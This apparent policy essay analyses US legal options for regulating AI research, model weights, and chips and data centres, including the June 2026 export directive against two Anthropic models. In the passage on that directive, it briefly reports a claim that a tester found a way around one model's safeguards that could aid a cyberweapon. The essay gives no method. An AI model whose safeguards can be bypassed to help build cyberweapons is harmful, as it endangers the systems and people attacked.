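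Anything that fits the definition is secret as soon as it exists, even if no official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A university physicist who works out a bomb design alone, without government money or documents, has created restricted data. She commits a crime if she passes it on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Officials can later release information they consider safe. In 1954 Congress relaxed the standard for release and allowed scientists to share some restricted data with the civilian nuclear industry.

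Mark and Scher describe how Congress could do something similar for AI by giving an agency the power to classify sensitive research, including work by companies and universities. Researchers could publish their findings once the agency declassified them. No agency has this power today. Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies infer authority over questions of great economic or political importance from vague statutes.

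According to Marc Andreessen, Biden administration officials told him in a private meeting in 2024 that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. This is the recollection of one participant, who opposes AI regulation. It also exaggerates the reach of the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted information about weapons and nuclear material. As Mark and Scher point out, the basic physics has been public since its discovery.

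Publishing the basic physics of nuclear weapons did limited harm because a bomb also requires material that is very hard to obtain. Secrecy about weapon designs added a second barrier. MIRI wants to restrict AI research because dangerous models may stop needing large numbers of chips, which would remove the material barrier for AI. Secrecy would then be the only barrier, which it never was for nuclear weapons. MIRI therefore proposes restricting chips and research together while the material barrier still exists.

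### What the First Amendment allows

US courts have considered whether the government can restrict an algorithm, because export law used to treat encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project. He described it in a paper and in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. He needed a government licence to export it. Bernstein argued that this requirement stopped him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it.

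A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that his software was speech. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a narrower view in 1999. As Mark and Scher read its opinion, the court protected Snuffle because Bernstein used it to communicate with other researchers, but did not protect object code, the version that instructs a machine. They add that *Bernstein* is not binding today because the case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it.

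*Junger v. Daley* (2000) also concerned encryption software. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The same code can also hide a criminal's messages, and the court added that judges must consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued over the online publication of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the First Amendment protects its expressive side. But it upheld the law's application to the program because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts allowed restrictions on exporting nuclear reactor software and on code for 3D-printed guns.

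The digital-rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that "code is speech." In 2026 it applied this principle to the export controls on Anthropic's models, although whether a model's weights count as speech is a separate question. The slogan is also incomplete, because *Junger* and *Corley* treat code as speech but let governments regulate what it does. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules.

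A ban on publishing research would face a much harder test than a rule on the function of code. It would be a prior restraint, a government order that forbids a communication in advance. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

The government failed this test in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. It succeeded in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A district judge blocked the article, reasoning that freedom of speech could not extend to information capable of ending all speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information.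 According to Mark and Scher, this is the only time a court has directly considered born secrecy, and no higher court reviewed the decision.

A paper on a better training method would have trouble meeting this standard. The damage would be irreparable in one sense, since readers can't unlearn a method, but it would not be direct or immediate. Someone would first have to write the code, obtain chips and data, train a model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for blocking publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. They noted in 2025 that the government had known how destructive a nuclear bomb was, while nobody had shown comparable destruction by AI. Better evidence could change the outcome, so they advise Congress to write the justification into the statute.

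Congress could also require researchers to get a licence before publishing. US courts sometimes accept licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify any refusal. A rule limited to how companies use a method would probably be even easier to defend, because researchers could still discuss the method freely.

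### Deciding what to ban

Even if a ban were constitutional, it would need a workable definition of what it covers. Google's method in *Ex parte Desjardins*, which helps a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, is a good test. The US patent office had to decide whether the method improved how a model works. An official applying MIRI's draft treaty would have to decide whether it could significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, which depends on what other people might build with it years later. Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult.

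MIRI's draft leaves such questions to an international technical body, which could revise the definition as the field changes. This flexibility makes technical sense, but it conflicts with American free-speech law. Judges distrust rules that give officials broad discretion over what people may publish, so the definition would be vulnerable in court.

US agencies also revise rules slowly. For a significant rule, the White House can take 90 days to review the proposal, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. A revision could therefore take 240 days even if the agency spent no time drafting. Congress could shorten this procedure or exempt the agency, as Mark and Scher recommend.

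### Finding forbidden research

Much of this research needs little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers worked out about half of them with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. That is more than most consumers own, but Scher considers it too little for inspectors to detect reliably.

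This is a problem for MIRI's own treaty, which would require monitoring only for groups of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. About half of the innovations in the study could have been developed on equipment below that limit. The treaty would ban the research, but its chip inspectors would have no routine way to detect it.

It is easier to spot someone putting an idea into practice. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so developers have to test them on more chips. Inspectors who monitor large data centres could review each training run's code for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might still discover a method, but it would risk exposure by using it at those sites.

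Scher expects the best evidence about the laboratories themselves to come from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A research treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, from interviews and code reviews to polygraphs and sting operations. Some would be intrusive, and Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

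Many of these methods also assume that humans do the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But an AI system that can do research has no colleagues who could report it, and anyone with its weights and enough chips can run more copies. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, which would make enforcement easier, but remains uncertain whether countries could verify a ban.

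### When two laboratories find the same idea

Secrecy also fails if someone else makes the same discovery, as happened in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions in theoretical computer science.

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A computer receives a list of conditions, each involving three variables that can be true or false, and must determine whether any combination of values satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 100 variables give about 10³⁰. Some known methods are faster than trying every combination, but the hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the hardest cases, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. In the new algorithms the exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists.

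Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on October 26, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day, describing the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was invaluable in exploring approaches.

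If the US government had classified OpenAI's proof just before the announcement, the order would not have kept the idea in one laboratory, because Anthropic had already had its own algorithm for more than a week. To contain the idea, officials would have had to know about both discoveries and silence both companies. A ban on publishing might still have delayed the simpler proofs, which followed publication.

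The algorithm itself endangers nobody. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version does no better than exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. A training method may also spread more slowly than this algorithm did. Computer scientists everywhere knew about the hypothesis, and they could check a proof without renting thousands of chips. Two laboratories are less likely to think of the same unpublished trick for training models more cheaply in the same month, and a rival would still have to test it at scale.

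Still, this coincidence was not unique. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two teams that used AI to solve the same problem without knowing about each other. Both had heard about the problem at a talk earlier that month. As more labs give similar AI systems the same open questions, such duplicate solutions will probably become more common.

Secrecy has occasionally gained valuable time. In 1940 physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists thought to make similar measurements, but they got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite this history in support of research secrecy, but the secret lasted only because the Germans made a mistake.

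A rule on algorithms is therefore most likely to be enforceable if it covers their use in large training runs, where inspectors can examine the code. Enforcing it would still require knowing where the chips are.

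## Rules on trained models

Someone who reads a paper on a new training method still has to collect data, rent chips and train a model. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough hardware to run it. Weights therefore don't fit neatly on either side of patent law's line between abstract ideas and patentable inventions, because they work like a machine even though people can copy them like a formula.

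A regulator has good reasons to target a model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the other parts of a model are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but produce meaningless output without trained weights. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) show that each component of an AI system has its own degree of openness, so a rule on weights does not have to restrict the code or the training data.

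### Export classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also created a classification, 4E091, for model weights.

The classification covered a model's weights (the values it learns in training) if developers had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and had not published the weights. Later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning data did not. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would normally refuse one except for 18 partner destinations such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could receive weights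 without a licence if they took specified security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the strict rules by noting that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently.

The exemptions depended on what was already public. Published weights needed no licence, and neither did a version of them that someone had fine-tuned modestly. A closed model was exempt if it was weaker than the best published one. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published model. The rule then amounts to two formulas:

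limit for closed models = max(10²⁶, N)

allowance for fine-tuning published models = max(2 × 10²⁵, N/4)

Suppose N is 4 × 10²⁵, the limit is 10²⁶ and the allowance is 2 × 10²⁵. If a developer then publishes a much better model and N rises to 2 × 10²⁶, the limit doubles to 2 × 10²⁶ and the allowance grows to 5 × 10²⁵. A single publication anywhere in the world could release many closed models from control.

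The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that no one would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one were free. It exempted published weights because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and thought their benefits outweighed their risks. For example, small research groups use published weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies have used them to build leading translation apps.

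This reasoning is sound as long as published models stay well behind the best closed ones. But it oddly meant a developer who needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them without a licence. It also made the limit depend on the least cautious developer. In July 2026 Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier. If 4E091 had still been in force, its limit would have trailed the best closed models by about that much.

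The rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet. Foreign customers could keep sending prompts while the model file stayed in a secure building.

Companies never had to comply. The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was rescinding the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department's stated reason was that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

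### Eighteen days in June 2026

Thirteen months later, the same department imposed a much broader control on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, the company withdrew both models from all customers.

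Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a regulation normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce had often sent these letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never one this broad.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

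On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick partly relaxed it, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained off limits. On June 30 he withdrew the whole directive in a letter stating that a licence was "no longer required", as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

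The withdrawal made the lawsuit less likely to settle anything, because US courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer applies. In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

A company can export something by sending it abroad. Under US law, it can also export technology or source code by "releasing" it to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The June directive is lawful on this theory only if Anthropic releases technology whenever Fable answers a foreign national's prompt.

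Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a stretch, because the user receives an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software as something other than an export, and that companies have relied on them since.

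In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. The bill is fairly weak evidence of that, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. Commerce's own opinions are better evidence against the directive.

The Commerce Department's best reply is that access to a model might amount to a slow release of it, if enough answers can transfer its abilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

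Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answer should not count as an export merely because answers can be used to distill the model. It draws an analogy to object code. Under export rules, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

The analogy is imperfect because a competitor may gain more from distilling a frontier model than from reconstructing an ordinary program. But the directive also applied to a person who asked one question, and nobody can distil a model from one answer. A limit on bulk querying would have addressed the danger of distillation much better.

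Commerce could instead have argued that particular answers are technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for operating a controlled cyberweapon might qualify. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this theory arguably works for dangerous answers. A blanket ban would then be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. But the letter named the two models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build or use.

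| What the rule controls | Whom it affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | Foreign employees and anyone who receives a copy | A user abroad can still get a dangerous answer |
| Dangerous answers | Users who ask for them | Filters must recognise them, and officials must define them |
| All access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export |

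The letter's stated legal basis had another weakness. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the directive applied to foreigners from every country. The other provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, suits a new kind of AI model better, although Commerce still had to show that access was an export.

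### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to take a milder approach. Under the order, national security agencies would build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the framework. If it does, they can give the government up to 30 days to examine it before they share it with their partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the order forbids officials to turn this into mandatory licensing.

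Critics say the framework became a licensing system anyway. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited this restricted release and the withdrawal of Fable as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

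Formally, the government cannot punish a developer for staying out of the framework. But after June 12 every developer knew that Commerce could send it a similar letter, and the government is also a large customer for many of these companies. OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step toward wider availability, which suggests it saw cooperation as the quickest way to reach the market. The critics are right about the practical effect, at least for the largest developers, although two models released in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system.

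A licensing statute would normally tell developers which models it covers and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. Developers therefore face some of the burdens of licensing without its usual protections. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

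### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule on weights may face a First Amendment challenge. If judges treat weights as speech, they may apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. They apply a more lenient test if they treat sharing weights as expressive conduct. The government then needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict more expression than necessary.

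In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights mainly instruct machines. Judges in *Bernstein* and later cases protected source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but nobody exchanges ideas by reading billions of numbers. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which may be easiest to explain by handing someone the lock. If everything that conveys information about itself were speech, padlocks would be speech, and so would kicking someone in the shins to show what a kick is.

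Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing weights to object code. They also compare an AI model to a skyscraper, whose structural plans convey information between engineers but still serve a function that the government may regulate. In *Securing the Weights* (2026), Trevino and Nikolich also regard distributing weights as conduct.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argues that a language model's weights deserve more protection than most algorithms, which only tell a machine how to do something. The weights are data that represent a large body of human writing, and developers make editorial choices about what goes into it. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's.

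He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive. His argument applies only to language models, and he leaves aside models that play Go or predict protein shapes. In *Emotional Perception*, the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar claim that weights are data rather than instructions. However, it was interpreting a patent statute, and its view does not bind American judges.

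The best evidence for Rozenshtein and for Mark and Scher is that people cannot read weights, but this does not prove their case. Paradis argues that unreadable encoding does not remove First Amendment protection, since nobody can read the pits on a CD and the music is still protected. Rozenshtein himself accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he does not regard the game's object code as speech.

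The unreadability of weights causes a different problem for Paradis. A CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, whereas a language model produces text that its developer never wrote and may disagree with. He acknowledges that weights transform their sources far more than ordinary compression does, but thinks current law disregards the difference. His editorial argument is strongest against a law that targets a model's opinions and weaker against one that targets its skill at breaking into computers, because that skill is not a point of view.

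EFF's principle that "code is speech" doesn't fit model weights well if it rests on programmers reading code. But EFF also argues that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as language models, and this argument works even if nobody can read the weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a related case for protecting model outputs, based on the public's right to receive ideas from any source.

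These arguments about users are stronger against some rules than others. A law that stops a company from sending its weights abroad leaves customers free to use the model online. The June directive cut off all customers, so it interfered much more with what people could read and write. A ban on publishing weights falls between the two, because most users could switch to an online service, but a researcher who studies a model's internal workings needs the weights themselves.

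Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein oppose speech protection for model weights, but they accept in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that some laws on weights would be unconstitutional. A ban on distributing models that criticise the president, for instance, should fail whether or not judges consider the weights speech.

The question was still open in the autumn of 2026. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating published weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech, however the question is resolved. This is sensible advice for a drafter, because clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would also answer most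 complaints about the June directive.

### What a drafter has to define

The first definition, that of the file, should not depend on the file's exact numbers, because anyone can change them. An engineer can round each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which shrinks a 200-gigabyte file to 50 gigabytes. Most of the numbers change, but the model may work almost as well. The definition in 4E091 avoids this problem because it covers any value learned during training.

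A rule also should not rely on product names, as the June letter did. A developer could retrain the model slightly and sell it under a new name, and naming one company's products invites suspicion that the government is targeting that company. EFF suspects the directive may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish technical criteria in an existing temporary category of export controls, so all developers would know what concerns the government.

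The drafter must also state whether access means holding the file or using the model. 4E091 applied only to the file, and it let US companies employ foreign researchers without a licence for each of them. The June directive covered both holding and using, and at first exempted nobody. Rozenshtein warns that shutting out foreign employees could remove the people needed to fix a dangerous model. Providers must also be able to carry out a rule on use. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so a ban aimed at some customers cut off all of them.

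Copies need separate treatment because a developer makes many of them just to run its service. Requiring permission for each copy would interrupt ordinary operations without making anyone safer. The important moment is when a copy first leaves the developer's control, through sale, theft or publication. Afterwards it is too late to restrict the file itself, so duties to test a model and guard its weights have to apply before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

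Models derived from other models are the hardest to define. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so a drafter can limit how much extra training is allowed, as 4E091 did for published models. A distilled model, however, may have a different architecture and contain none of the original weights. It would have fallen outside 4E091 if its own training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however much it had learned from a controlled model. Officials could try to prove where its training data came from, but the evidence is mostly on the new developer's servers. The White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, and American inspectors cannot simply enter a Chinese laboratory to check.

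The AI Diffusion rule covered models trained abroad in only one case. If a foreign developer used advanced chips made with American technology to train a closed model above the limit, US export law applied to the weights as well.

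## Rules on chips and data centres

Regulating chips gives a government power over AI, even over models trained abroad, that it can't get by regulating methods and files. The United States has built most of its AI export law around chips.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the usual reasons for preferring hardware as a target for regulation. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a few companies dominate its supply chain. They rated compute high on all four properties, but rated algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

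### The four properties in 2026

Large clusters are detectable mainly because of the power they use. A standard server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20,000-chip cluster of the kind Amazon's cloud division had announced needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By contrast, someone developing a new training method may need only a whiteboard and a few chips.

Individual sites are still fairly easy to find. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, and shows that villages disappeared to make room for it. Measuring a whole country's capacity is much harder. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Satellite images also don't show which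 model is training inside a building.

Hardware is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Nobody can keep others from using a published method, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But cloud computing lets people use chips they do not hold. On the usual reading of US export rules, until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in a third country.

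Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but no unit exists for how much a new algorithm adds. Checking what the chips have done is harder than counting them. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

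The argument from supply-chain concentration has held up best. Anyone with the right training might invent an algorithm, but Nvidia, TSMC and ASML still have no equals. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Ansari nevertheless expects the supply chain to become less concentrated, which would leave governments less time to take advantage of its concentration.

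### Which chips need a licence

US export rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and including it prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

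For years officials refused by default to license exports of such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this on January 15. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

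The seller's sales of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and the exports must not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller says.

The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers and keeping unauthorised users out. The seller must also give the government a list of remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. These checks rely heavily on paperwork. Ansari points out that export controls alone do not let officials verify where a chip is, or who is using it, after the sale.

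The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, added two licence requirements. One applies to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. The other applies to data centres that rent out computing power. Both rules depend on where a company has its headquarters as well as where the chips go:

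| Transaction | US position since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American seller exports H200s to a company in Beijing | Licence needed, decided case by case if the seller meets the January conditions |
| The seller exports B200s to the same company | Licence needed, normally refused |
| The seller exports H200s to that company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence needed, normally refused |
| The seller exports H200s to a Malaysian cloud company | Licence needed |
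| The seller exports H200s to an American company's data centre in Malaysia | Exempt from the new country requirement, but the seller must report the sale |
| A Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H200s to the Beijing company | Licence needed, decided case by case |

The results are not entirely consistent, because the Beijing company has a better chance of getting H200s at home, under Chinese jurisdiction, than at its subsidiary in Singapore. The January rule was partly a decision about trade, and the Bureau justified it as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. The Bureau would probably have written the rule differently if its only aim had been to limit China's computing power.

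### From selling chips to renting them out

Rented chips had been outside export controls because the Bureau had said in older opinions that remote use is not an export. The 2009 opinion covered computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That opinion made sense when export law dealt with things that cross borders. A customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Malaysia sends instructions and receives results, but the chip stays in Malaysia.

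In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it now wants to bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. (A recent executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The new rule requires a company to get a licence before exporting or transferring an advanced chip if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chip to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

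Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required a report. So the rule also covers customers who could adapt or run a leading model on the chips they rent but could not train one. Data centres that share work as a single system count together toward the threshold.

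The Bureau formally still regulates chips, but in practice it now regulates the service they are used to provide. It requires licences for shipments and transfers, and under US export law a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in how someone there uses an item. If a Malaysian data centre that has served only local banks signs a large Chinese customer, its owner needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks. A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days to get one.

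This legal basis is sounder than that of the June directive against Anthropic, which depended on treating an answer to a prompt as an export of technology. It may still lead to litigation, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about earlier rentals contestable.

The rule also exempts data centres from needing a licence to provide computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, because the Bureau sees no comparable security threat in them. A drafter who starts with hardware may therefore end up asking what it is used for, as patent examiners do with an algorithm. That question is harder for a cloud company to answer, because the company sees little of what its customers compute.

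### How far China's hardware lags

The best evidence that export controls have had an effect comes from the research group Epoch AI, which published both studies of Huawei. The Horinger campus, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They blame US export controls for Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips.

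Comparing two sites can be misleading. Everlyn and colleagues put total data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 gigawatts in China, which is over 40 percent of the American total. Their figures include data centres that do no AI work, and less efficient chips do less arithmetic with the same electricity. China therefore probably has less than 40 percent of America's AI computing capacity, but the Horinger figure alone is not enough to determine how much less.

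The United States restricts both finished chips and the machines that make them, including ASML's most advanced ones. Restricting the machines makes it harder for Huawei to manufacture good chips, but restricting Nvidia's sales helps Huawei by sending it Chinese buyers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. Huawei's difficulties are therefore good evidence for controls on machines and weaker evidence for controls on chips. Those difficulties do make the rule on rentals more effective, because a data centre in Malaysia cannot easily replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's.

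Chip restrictions have set back Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the global model race, and many of the open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months are Chinese. Rented chips and distillation may explain part of this. A government can limit a rival's computing power by restricting chips, but the rival may still build good models with what it has left.

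### Registers and functions inside the chip

Export rules apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register that would keep track of AI chips after that. If factories reported every chip they made, inspectors could compare the total with what they found in data centres. The comparison would have to be very accurate. If factories reported a million chips and inspectors found 98 percent of them, the missing 20,000 would be enough for the Amazon cluster.

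Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China, goes further. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either government stop them at any time.

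Some of this technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale, from those that governments could deploy now to those that are speculative. The ones for monitoring range widely:

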